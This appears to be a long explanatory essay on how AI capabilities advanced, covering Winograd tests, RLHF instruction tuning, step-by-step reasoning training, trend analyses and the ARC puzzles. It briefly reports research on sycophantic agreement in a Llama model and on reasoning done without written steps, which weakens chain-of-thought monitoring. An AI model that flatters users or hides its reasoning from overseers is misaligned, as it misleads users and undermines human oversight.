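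Yanai Elazar and colleagues argued in 2021 that much of the apparent progress on the schemas came from lax scoring, patterns left in the questions despite efforts to remove them, and knowledge leaked through the training data. When they corrected for these, scores dropped significantly. However, they studied models trained specifically on the task, so their analysis doesn't cover GPT-3, which was not. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 reported that 132 of the schemas appeared in some form in its training text, but that the model did only slightly worse on the examples with no overlap.

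Other researchers asked models to choose the correct explanation for an answer. When Kocijan and colleagues wrote their review, models that chose the right noun often failed to choose the right reason. The reviewers, who included two of the test's designers, concluded that the test was easy for people and easy to grade but did not adequately measure common sense. They had assumed that because people use knowledge of the world to resolve these pronouns, machines would have to as well.

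This is a fair reading of the evidence from 2019 to 2022. But if researchers decide after each success that the test never needed common sense, no result could ever count as its arrival. Broader tests with secret questions are a better guide, and several existed by 2026.

### Everyday reasoning in 2026

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers started from questions that at least one of five leading models had missed in at least one of four tries in May or June 2026. Each question also had to be simple and relatable, and it had to be surprising that a model would fail it. They then grouped the questions into 136 families of four close variants.

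The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and they got every question right at least once in four tries. Kelly and colleagues' stricter measure counts a family only if the model answers all four variants correctly on every try. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that measure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

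To pass a family of four questions, each asked four times, a model has to get all sixteen answers right. If mistakes fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would pass about 61% of families. The actual figure is much higher, so the mistakes must cluster on particular questions that the models get right only some of the time. The test uses questions that a model had already gotten wrong, so the scores also understate how reliable these models are on ordinary easy questions.

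Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped far less with images than with text. Misjudging a position, direction or path made up 31% of wrong answers, and miscounting objects made up 23% (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Only four of the 136 families specifically test commonsense and physical reasoning, such as gravity or the fact that hidden objects still exist. The exam is therefore better evidence about consistency on easy questions than about common sense as McCarthy meant it.

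SimpleBench comes closer to that meaning. It has over 200 multiple-choice text questions about space and time, social situations and deliberate tricks. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The SimpleBench team has since crossed out its statement that people outperform every model. Nine people make a rough baseline, but people no longer clearly lead on written questions of this sort.

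This is a big change from early 2025. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reported that leading models could solve graduate-level problems yet still failed some elementary ones, and that making models larger did not seem to close the gap. Kelly and colleagues still found a gap in consistency, though it is now fairly small for the best models.

### What changed in use

As Kocijan and colleagues recall, the designers of the Winograd test believed that once someone solved it, researchers would be able to build agents for tasks that only people had been able to do. This is close to a missing-piece forecast. The test has since been solved, and Kocijan and colleagues call the actual outcome "sobering".

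Language models first scored clearly above chance on the pronoun test in 2018 and reached about 90% in November 2019. If the test had measured the last missing ingredient, 2020 should have been a remarkable year for AI products. OpenAI did open GPT-3 in June 2020, but only to selected developers, and ChatGPT didn't reach the general public until November 2022.

In October 2019 Google announced that it was using BERT to interpret about one in ten English-language searches in the United States. Its examples involved small words such as "to" that change what a query means, so better use of context was reaching a real product. But BERT systems were still scoring about 75% on the schemas at the time, so this benefit came before systems reached 90%. By March 2021, OpenAI counted more than 300 applications built on GPT-3, but there was no earlier trend to compare that with.

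Translation is a better test, because it was already a large business and sometimes requires this skill. In German, "shovel" is feminine and "rake" is masculine. To translate a sentence in which a gardener preferred the shovel to the rake "because it was poorly made", a program has to determine which tool "it" means before it can choose a pronoun. In 2021, almost two years after a model had matched people on the original schemas, Denis Emelin and Rico Sennrich tested translation systems on WinoGrande sentences of this kind, and the systems did poorly.

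Kocijan and colleagues wrote in 2022 that almost all successful AI applications avoided the need for common sense. This was probably because the models of 2019 had too little of it, not because it had little value. They had enough to choose between two nouns, but not enough for anyone to trust them with a job. Each larger model then gained more common sense from text prediction, while developers also changed how models were trained and what they could do. Several things had therefore improved by the time chatbots had a mass audience, and no one can say how much of the chatbots' usefulness came from common sense.

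## Instruction following: how post-training turned text predictors into assistants

The chatbots that reached a mass audience at the end of 2022 differed from the GPT-3 of 2020 mainly in doing what people asked. Few critics had listed this as something AI lacked, probably because it didn't look like a gap. Ordinary programs do nothing except follow instructions written in the right form, and by about 1970 Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU was moving simulated blocks in response to typed English. The gap became obvious only once language models had many skills that people found hard to use.

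Still, some people had named the missing ingredient. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, had worked on the problem for years, but mostly as a safety problem. When OpenAI announced its solution in January 2022, Axios's *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) remarked that most people think any AGI must be honest and inoffensive, which comes close to naming the ingredient. More recently, *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026) compared instruction following to rapid instructed task learning, people's ability to do a new task as soon as somebody explains it.

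### What a text predictor does with a request

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story requests in French, including one about a child whose imaginary friend makes time travel possible. Requests like this often appear on the web in lists of writing exercises, so more exercises are a reasonable prediction of what comes next.

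When the researchers asked what a certain list in a piece of code was for, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options and didn't pick one. The researchers chose these prompts to make a point, but they also reported that GPT-3 answered the code question about half the time, so it had an ability that it often didn't use.

Models that have only been pretrained still treat an instruction as text to complete. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) shows a recent small model from the French company Mistral doing this, alongside a tuned version that carries out the instruction.

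Users could get around the problem by writing a prompt that resembled the start of a document in which good answers follow questions, but finding one that worked took skill. Two of Ouyang's coauthors each spent an hour competing to find the best prompt, and the team used the winning one to make its tests fairer to GPT-3.

### Training on human preferences

OpenAI's method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), made that skill largely unnecessary. Paul Christiano, the proponent of gradual takeoff, had helped develop it in 2017 for simulated robots and video games.

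The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, who wrote good answers to requests, many of which came from customers. It then trained GPT-3 to predict those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This is the same next-word training as before, on a much smaller and better-chosen set of documents.

Comparing answers is easier than writing them, so in the second stage the labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs. With rankings for 33,000 prompts, the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt x and an answer y and gives a single number, r(x, y). For each pair, training reduces this quantity:

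loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, other answer))

The function σ, the same S-shaped function as in METR's formula, turns the difference in scores into an estimated probability that a labeler prefers the first answer. If the reward model scores the preferred answer one point higher, that probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the preferred answer one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and training corrects the scores more strongly.

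The labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the reward model had a noisy target. Reward models did almost as well, correctly predicting about 70% of the choices made by labelers whose data they had not been trained on.

In the third stage, the language model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without some restraint, the language model could drift toward odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. The researchers therefore maximized the reward minus a penalty for drifting:

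r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) ÷ π₀(y | x))

In this formula, π is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer y, π₀ is the probability it assigned after supervised fine-tuning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the model is now ten times as likely to give an answer as it was after supervised fine-tuning, the penalty is 2.3β. Training for the final version also included some ordinary pretraining text, because models otherwise got worse at several reading and translation tests.

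### A small tuned model against a large untuned one

The researchers called the tuned models InstructGPT and tested them on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. Labelers preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion, even when GPT-3 was given the contest-winning prompt. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given the prompt. On tasks such as summarizing, where answers should use only a supplied text, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

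Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took about 1.8% as much computing as GPT-3's pretraining, a small share but more than Davidson and colleagues estimated.

OpenAI had trained GPT-3 in several sizes on the same amount of text, so the 175-billion-parameter version took about 135 times as much computing as the 1.3-billion-parameter one. An increase that large takes about three and a half years from growth in computing budgets alone, or about a year and a half when better methods are included. Judged by labelers' preferences, tuning helped at least as much as that increase in computing.

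People found the small model more pleasant to use and preferred it, but it lacked the knowledge of a model 135 times its size, and it did slightly worse on a test of truthfulness than an untuned model of its own size. Many of the prompts also came from people who were already using early InstructGPT models, which gave InstructGPT an advantage. Ouyang and colleagues checked this with prompts customers had written for GPT-3, and the results did not change significantly. InstructGPT also struggled with requests that had several constraints, and it tended to accept false premises. For example, it offered several theories when a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

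Other researchers got models to follow instructions without using human ratings. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, took 62 existing datasets, for tasks such as translation and judging whether a review is positive, and wrote ten templates for each to turn its entries into plain requests. They trained a 137-billion-parameter Google model on these requests and called the result FLAN. They tested each type of task on a version trained without any datasets of that type. FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw worked examples. A version trained on the same data without the instructions did much worse on new kinds of task, so the gain did not come just from the extra training.

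Sanh, Webson and colleagues did much the same in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) with T0, an 11-billion-parameter model. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets at about a sixteenth of the size.

FLAN and T0 did well on benchmarks, but their training data was less suited than InstructGPT's to what customers wanted. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on each dataset, labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN version's 78% of the time and to the T0 version's 79% of the time. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers did with its models, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

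Wei and colleagues also found that tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar kinds of tasks. This is consistent with the success of OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter model, which labelers judged on much the same kinds of requests it had trained on.

### Did tuning add ability or reveal it?

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described tuning as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, because the tuning was too brief to teach it much. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which format to use with people.

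If that's right, a few examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues tuned a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on 1,000 prompts and answers, mostly from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, with no reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, people rated its answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as those of an OpenAI model trained with RLHF 65% of the time. It also did better than the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples. The model could hold a conversation even though the 1,000 examples contained none, and adding 30 sample conversations made it much better at this.

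GPT-4 still won 57% of its comparisons, so a thousand examples can accomplish a lot, but what the rest of post-training contributes remains open. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) investigated this by allowing changes only to the network's output layer, on the assumption that a superficial change should fit there. These changes were enough to make answers safe and inoffensive, but they fell short of full post-training on math word problems and a test of truthfulness.

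Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, saw no reason why a superficial change should have to fit in the last layer. They proposed a definition in terms of information:

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given a model's weights θ

The program can include a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. If a short program is enough, the model already contained most of what the task requires. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so the researchers reported the shortest programs they found.

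Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored no higher than 26.6% on an instruction-following test when starting from random weights. Starting from its pretrained weights, it reached 68.5%, but only with a program of about three megabytes. After post-training, making the program longer than about one kilobyte made little difference. Post-training therefore made it easy to use an ability that pretraining had already made available.

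SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, is a less clear case. The best score the researchers could reach was 49.6% after pretraining and 70.5% after post-training, which suggests that post-training added something. But the developers of both models had included practice data for this test in post-training, which may explain part of the effect.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found a similar pattern in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The components that make it agree with a user's stated opinion existed before tuning. Tuning more than doubled the average effect of the ten strongest of these, but left the components that retrieve the answer almost unchanged.

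The hypothesis holds up fairly well for following instructions but less well for difficult problems. Zhou and colleagues proposed it before developers began using reinforcement learning on a large scale to teach reasoning. It also partly vindicates the missing-piece forecast, because a little extra training made much of the ability models already had far easier to use. But if that training mostly revealed existing ability, it could not take models much beyond what they had learned in pretraining.

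### From a developers' product to ChatGPT

| Date | What became available | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | GPT-3 without tuning | Selected developers |
| January 2021 | An early InstructGPT, in beta | OpenAI's developer customers |
| September–October 2021 | Papers on FLAN and T0 | Researchers |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT as the default model | OpenAI's developer customers |
| November 30, 2022 | ChatGPT | The public, free |

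The first demonstration therefore came at least 22 months before general release. It is harder to say when performance became reliable. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues checked their model's responses to 50 prompts by hand and found that 44 met the prompt's requirements, so models could mostly handle ordinary requests by then.

ChatGPT had a million users within five days, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023. By March, 14% of American adults had tried it, according to a Pew poll. No earlier ingredient had produced such a visible public response.

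OpenAI had not expected ChatGPT to become so popular. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), staff said they saw it as a "research preview" of two-year-old technology. One early sign of its popularity was that about 10% of a small test group used it every day, a team member recalled to The Verge (2024).

ChatGPT's user counts start from zero, so they can't show a break from an earlier trend, but they can help answer the narrower question of whether people came for the training method, the chat interface or the free access.

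The training method was clearly not enough by itself, since developers had been paying for tuned models for well over a year without anything similar happening. However, VentureBeat reported at the time of the launch that OpenAI's previous model for developers, davinci-002, had used only supervised fine-tuning, while its successor, davinci-003, used true RLHF. Davinci-003 came out at about the same time as ChatGPT, so the full method may have been new to customers too. But davinci-003 had the same kind of training as ChatGPT and caused no comparable stir. ChatGPT's makers also told Heaven that its benchmark scores hardly differed from those of earlier models, and that the change was in how accessible and usable it was.

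A free chat page wasn't enough to attract this many people either. In August 2022 Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 3 free to Americans, but it was trained mainly for conversation and never became as popular. DeepMind had a chatbot called Sparrow that combined human feedback with web search, but held it back for safety reasons, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*.

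The chat format also came partly from training. OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT that could answer follow-up questions and admit mistakes. Still, the effect of 30 sample conversations on Zhou and colleagues' model suggests that learning to chat was a small step for a model that could already follow instructions.

Being free probably explains much of ChatGPT's scale. In December 2026 it had over 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom over 100 million paid, according to Bloomberg figures in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. About eleven in twelve users paid nothing, but it's hard to believe that the 100 million who did pay came only because the first version was free.

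The most likely explanation is that the training was necessary for the jump, and that releasing the trained model on a free chat page determined when it came. Nobody ran an experiment that would settle the question, such as launching the same page with a monthly fee.

IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reported that ChatGPT added 200 million weekly users in about two months in the autumn of 2026, twice the number of monthly users it gained in its first two months. By then it could do much more than follow instructions, so the later growth is poor evidence about that ability.

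The history fits Christiano's expectation that a worse version comes first. Labelers preferred GPT-3 with a good prompt to GPT-3 without one, the supervised version to both, and the version trained with the full method to all three. Developers also found uses for the early versions. Public use still jumped, because most people had never tried the earlier versions and got access to the best one in a single day.

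## Step-by-step reasoning

In 2022, ChatGPT did roughly the same amount of computing for each word of its answer, whether it was responding to a hard math problem or a greeting, and it usually began answering immediately. A leading researcher had described this limitation three years earlier, using terms from psychology.

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Daniel Kahneman divided thought into System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. For most people, System 1 answers 2 + 2, and System 2 has to work out 17 × 24. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, applied the idea to AI in a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2019. He argued that neural networks had become good at System 1 tasks, such as recognizing a face, but still needed System 2, the step-by-step thinking that people can put into words. He wanted to achieve this with a new design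 of neural network that would attend to a few concepts at a time and learn how causes lead to effects, rather than by adding a logic program to the network.

Developers ended up supplying much of System 2 without redesigning the network. They got the model to write out its working before it answered.

### From scratchpads to o1

Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that a model can do only a limited amount of computing in one step, so writing down intermediate results helps it solve complex problems. It can read each result back in and continue from there. For 17 × 24, it can write 340 for 17 × 20 and 68 for 17 × 4, then add them.

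In late 2021 Maxwell Nye and colleagues at Google trained models on examples that included the intermediate steps, which they called a scratchpad. A few weeks later Jason Wei and colleagues, also at Google, got a similar effect without training by putting eight worked solutions in the prompt for the model to imitate. They called the steps it wrote a chain of thought. This helped only very large models, while small ones wrote fluent steps that made no sense.

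In May 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues reported that, even without worked examples, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised an OpenAI model's score on grade-school math problems from 10% to 41%. That phrase can't teach arithmetic, so the model must have had much of this ability already.

In STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner (2022), Eric Zelikman and colleagues tried to train a model to reason step by step by using reasoning it had written itself. The model attempted each problem, and a program kept the reasoning whenever the final answer was right. When the model failed, the researchers gave it the answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led there. They trained the model on everything they had kept, then repeated the cycle. One weakness of this method is that it also keeps bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

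Reinforcement learning on checkable answers goes further, because the model also learns from its failures. OpenAI released the first model of this kind, o1, as a preview on September 12, 2024, but never published the details of its training. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) dates the first convincing results to mid-2023, more than a year before outsiders saw any. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls spending the night of those results at the office with a colleague, trying to take in that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves.

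In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 with its weights and a description of how it worked. DeepSeek had trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone and no examples of human reasoning. During training its solutions grew longer, and it began to recheck its own steps.

| Date | Method | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Scratchpads | Evaluating polynomials | 32% | 51% |
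| January 2022 | Chain-of-thought prompting, on Google's largest model | Grade-school math | 18% | 57% |
| March 2022 | STaR, on a small model | Grade-school math | 6% | 11% |
| September 2024 | o1, compared with GPT-4o | AIME, a contest for strong high-school students | 12% | 74% |
| January 2025 | R1-Zero, compared with its own starting point | AIME | 16% | 71% |

Models first demonstrated step-by-step reasoning in late 2021, and it reached general release in September 2024, when paying ChatGPT users got o1-preview. When it became reliable depends on the type of problem. GPT-4 got 92% of grade-school math problems right in March 2023, but models did not solve contest problems reliably until 2025.

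### One training step

Suppose a problem asks for the last digit of 7¹⁰⁰. Powers of 7 end in 7, 9, 3, 1 and then repeat, so the answer is 1. The model writes eight separate solutions, two of which end in the right answer. A program checks only the final answers and gives those two solutions a reward of 1 and the rest 0.

DeepSeek's method compares each reward r with the others in its group:

A = (r − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

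The average here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is about +1.73 for the two right solutions and −0.58 for the six wrong ones. The program then adjusts the network's weights to increase the following quantity, averaged over every word of every solution:

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

In this formula, ρ is the word's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps ρ within the stated limits. With ε at 0.2, a common choice, if a word in a correct solution had a probability of 10%, training stops rewarding increases above 12%. This keeps one lucky solution from changing the model too much.

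Every word of a correct solution gets the same credit, including any false starts. But over many thousands of problems, a habit like checking the result appears more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones, so training makes it more common. A typical academic experiment uses 128 problems per step with eight solutions each, so the model writes 1,024 solutions before each update.

If all eight solutions are wrong, every reward equals the average, A is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will fail all eight times 92% of the time. This kind of reinforcement learning is good at making occasional successes common but has much more trouble producing the first success.

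### Did progress speed up?

Epoch AI's April 2026 study, whose method of scoring curves on later data came up earlier, followed four metrics.

| Metric | What it covers | Acceleration? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks, combined by Ho and colleagues' method | Yes |
| METR's 50% time horizon, as a logarithm | Mostly software tasks | Yes |
| Combined math index | Contest problems and harder ones up to research level | Yes |
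| WeirdML index | Unusual machine learning problems, with five attempts and no outside tools | No |

The eight candidate curves included a single straight line, a pair of unconnected lines (one for reasoning models and one for all others), and a line that could bend once, at a point fitted to the data. The other five could all steepen over time.

On the first three metrics taken together, the two unconnected lines gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started above the old line and then improved two to three times as fast. This conclusion held when Epoch repeated the analysis with four ways of choosing the data, such as using only record-setting models or only the main releases of three companies. When Epoch left out data points, the best-performing curve sometimes changed on individual metrics, because several of the steepening curves performed nearly as well, so the exact rate of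 improvement is uncertain.

On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted the data best. Epoch suggests that developers hadn't targeted such constrained conditions in their reinforcement learning. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break in the trend would have been hard to see.

Epoch AI reported in a September 2026 update that the best non-reasoning models had been gaining about 6 points a year on the capabilities index, while the best reasoning models gained 14. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, the trend line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026, it was about 18 points above an extension of the old line, or nearly three years of progress. Roughly a quarter of that lead came from the initial jump and the rest from the faster trend.

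The same data contain a cleaner test, because DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, which it had released less than a month before. V3 scores 133.1 on the index and R1 scores 139.7, so reasoning training added 6.6 points with pretraining held fixed, or about a year of progress at the old rate. The gain on METR's time horizon was much smaller. Earlier data published by Epoch AI put V3 at 18 minutes and R1 at 27, which is only about four months of progress if horizons double every seven months. The two uncertainty ranges overlap heavily.

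### A break that came before o1

That earlier Epoch analysis also found that the index's growth had nearly doubled, from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, but like Ho and colleagues, it dated the change to April 2024, before o1-preview came out. Even the 90% interval, from March 2023 to August 2024, ended just before the release. Growth in METR's time horizon, by contrast, sped up by 40% in October 2024.

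The method probably explains part of why the break appears in April, before o1's release in September. The analysis required the two lines to meet at the break, so it couldn't represent a jump. If progress jumped in September and then ran faster, the fitted line would have to bend earlier to reach the higher points. Epoch's later reasoning line, extended backward, meets the non-reasoning line in early February 2024, which shows how large this effect could be. The fit could plausibly put the break in April, between February and September, even if nothing changed until o1.

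But progress on the index sped up before o1. The best score hardly moved in the year after GPT-4, from 126.2 in March 2023 to 126.5 in February 2024. It then rose to 130.0 by June 2024 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model. Over the twelve months from February 2024, the best non-reasoning models gained 11 points, not far short of the reasoning models' 14. The old rate of 6 points a year is an average of a nearly flat year and a fast one.

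Reasoning models may explain some of that year's fast progress, because developers reused what they had learned from them to improve ordinary models. In March 2025 DeepSeek updated V3, its ordinary model, with techniques from R1's training, and V3's score rose by four points. But this can't explain the gains of early 2024, when no reasoning model was on sale.

METR's later date makes sense given how the first reasoning models did on its tasks. Its data put o1-preview at 22 minutes, barely above the 19 minutes for the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and below the 30 minutes for the version Anthropic released in October. Being able to solve contest problems evidently didn't mean a model could complete a long software task. The gains on long tasks came over the following year, as developers extended the training to such work.

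Comparing V3 with R1 shows directly that reasoning training had an effect, but the field was already speeding up for other reasons before it was introduced.

### New ability or better aim?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems that its base model, the version before this training, could not. They compared the two versions, counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeded.

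The choice of k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, can change which model scores higher. A trained model might always solve six problems out of ten and never solve the other four, while a base model has a 1% chance of solving each of the ten on any attempt. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 60% and the base model averages 1%. With 256 attempts, the trained model still scores 60%, but the base model averages 92%.

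Real models behaved somewhat like this. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models caught up and passed them when given tens or hundreds of attempts, on every math benchmark and in every model family tested. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved on the first attempt rose from 26% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

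Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest solvable problems in a grade-school set and found that the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 out of 25. They also found that the base model was already fairly likely to write the trained model's solutions. By contrast, a small model that DeepSeek trained on written reasoning from the stronger model R1 beat its own base model however many attempts each was given.

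Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model find its good solutions more efficiently but makes its solutions somewhat less varied. They tested fairly small models and left open whether much longer training would change the result.

The best reply to Yue and colleagues is *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (December 2025). It used controlled tasks and found real gains from RL at 128 attempts, but only when pretraining had not already covered the task heavily and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Pretraining had already heavily covered the math and coding benchmarks that Yue and colleagues used, so their result and the opposite results on unfamiliar puzzles can both be right.

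*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that timing also matters. Early in training, the model mostly strengthens solutions it already favors, which narrows its range. Later, once those solutions are close to certain, a rare better one can start to become more likely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) is more optimistic and proposes ordering the problems so that training extends what the model can solve. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a review from February 2026, reports a similar consensus that training sharpens what a model can already do and may add something new near the limit of its competence.

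As with instruction tuning, the distinction matters less to users than to forecasters. A right answer among 256 attempts is of little use unless something can pick it out, so making a model likely to solve a problem it used to solve once in a hundred attempts is a large practical gain. Forecasts depend on the distinction because training that only draws out existing ability needs ever better base models to keep producing gains.

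### Reasoning without writing

Base models have kept improving in a way that blurs the line between System 1 and System 2. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, found that the lower a base model's perplexity, the better the model solves problems without writing anything down. Perplexity measures the uncertainty in a model's predictions of the next word. A perplexity of ten is equivalent, on average, to choosing among ten equally likely words.

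draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence for the same link. Both works are mainly about safety, since people can't read reasoning that a model doesn't write. But they also bear on what the ingredient was. Some problems that took a page of working in 2022 now take none, and the improvement comes from ordinary next-word training, which was supposed to provide only System 1.

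Changes to the network's architecture can have a similar effect. According to press reports cited by draganover, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its intermediate results through the same layers several times, so it can do more steps of computation before it writes a word.

### Two years to the largest effect

People were slow to take up reasoning models, apparently because most didn't bother to pick a slower model from a menu. In August 2025, eleven months after the release of o1-preview, Sam Altman wrote that only 7% of ChatGPT's Plus subscribers and fewer than 1% of its free users had been using a reasoning model on a given day. These figures rose to 24% and 7% after OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched automatically to longer reasoning.

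The most dramatic results came in mathematics. By mid-2025, models had matched the world's best high-school students. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published results on 372 open research problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 such problems. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%, and 42% came with a complete computer-checked proof. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at this level.

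On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Byrnes had used the problem to show how long a famous question can stay open. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported the proof the same day.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had fallen in six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. By AI Impacts' formula, mathematics moved more than 33 years ahead of its old trend, well over the ten years that the group requires for a substantial jump. It took many separate results over half a year, however, and more than one company's models.

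Epoch's index, by contrast, rose in a nearly straight line from September 2024 until at least June 2026, when the best public model was within a point of the trend. The two records are compatible because a model scores zero on a research problem until it is strong enough to solve it. The index also covers only models that Epoch could test, and the laboratories used stronger internal models for some of this work.

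Long written reasoning was almost certainly necessary for these results. Leech and colleagues estimate that each October result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words), costing $100 to $1,000. That is too little computing for the swarms of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before, but far more reasoning than a model can do without writing it out.

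But reasoning models had been on sale for two years by then, and the early ones did nothing similar. In the meantime, developers had improved pretraining, run far more reinforcement learning and let models work much longer on each problem. Only the last two extend step-by-step reasoning. Comparing V3 with R1 suggests that the first form of reasoning training was worth about a year of progress, which is a lot for one method but much less than the gap between contest problems and the Riemann hypothesis.

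The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. But in *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects some of the ideas to become useful once mathematicians have understood them, and he points out that mathematics has usually become useful in this slow way.

Outsiders can't assign the credit much more precisely, because OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the problems. The informative experiment would be to give the same problems to the same model with written reasoning switched off, and to o1 with as much computing as it could use.

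## Solving unfamiliar puzzles: the ARC tests

Developers can train a model on huge numbers of old contest problems before it tries a new one. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill gained this way is poor evidence of intelligence. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, he wrote, developers can "buy" almost any level of skill at a task. A person who plays chess well must be intelligent, because they had to learn the game with abilities that also work on other tasks, but a chess program may play well without such abilities.

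Chollet thought the missing ingredient was the ability to learn new skills efficiently. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that are new to it. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent one ends up better at the task. He said this definition gave researchers something to measure, but didn't claim it was the only valid one.

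To measure it, he made the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, a set of 1,000 puzzles on colored grids. Each puzzle has about three examples of an input grid and the matching output. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. Here is a simplified version of one of his puzzles, with R for a red square and B for a blue one:

```
Example 1               Example 2               Test
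Input      Output       Input      Output       Input
. . . .    . . . .      . . R .    . . . .      . . . .
R . B .    . R B .      . . . .    . . . .      . . . .
. . . .    . . . .      . . . .    . . R .      B . . R
. . . .    . . . .      . . B .    . . B .      . . . .
```

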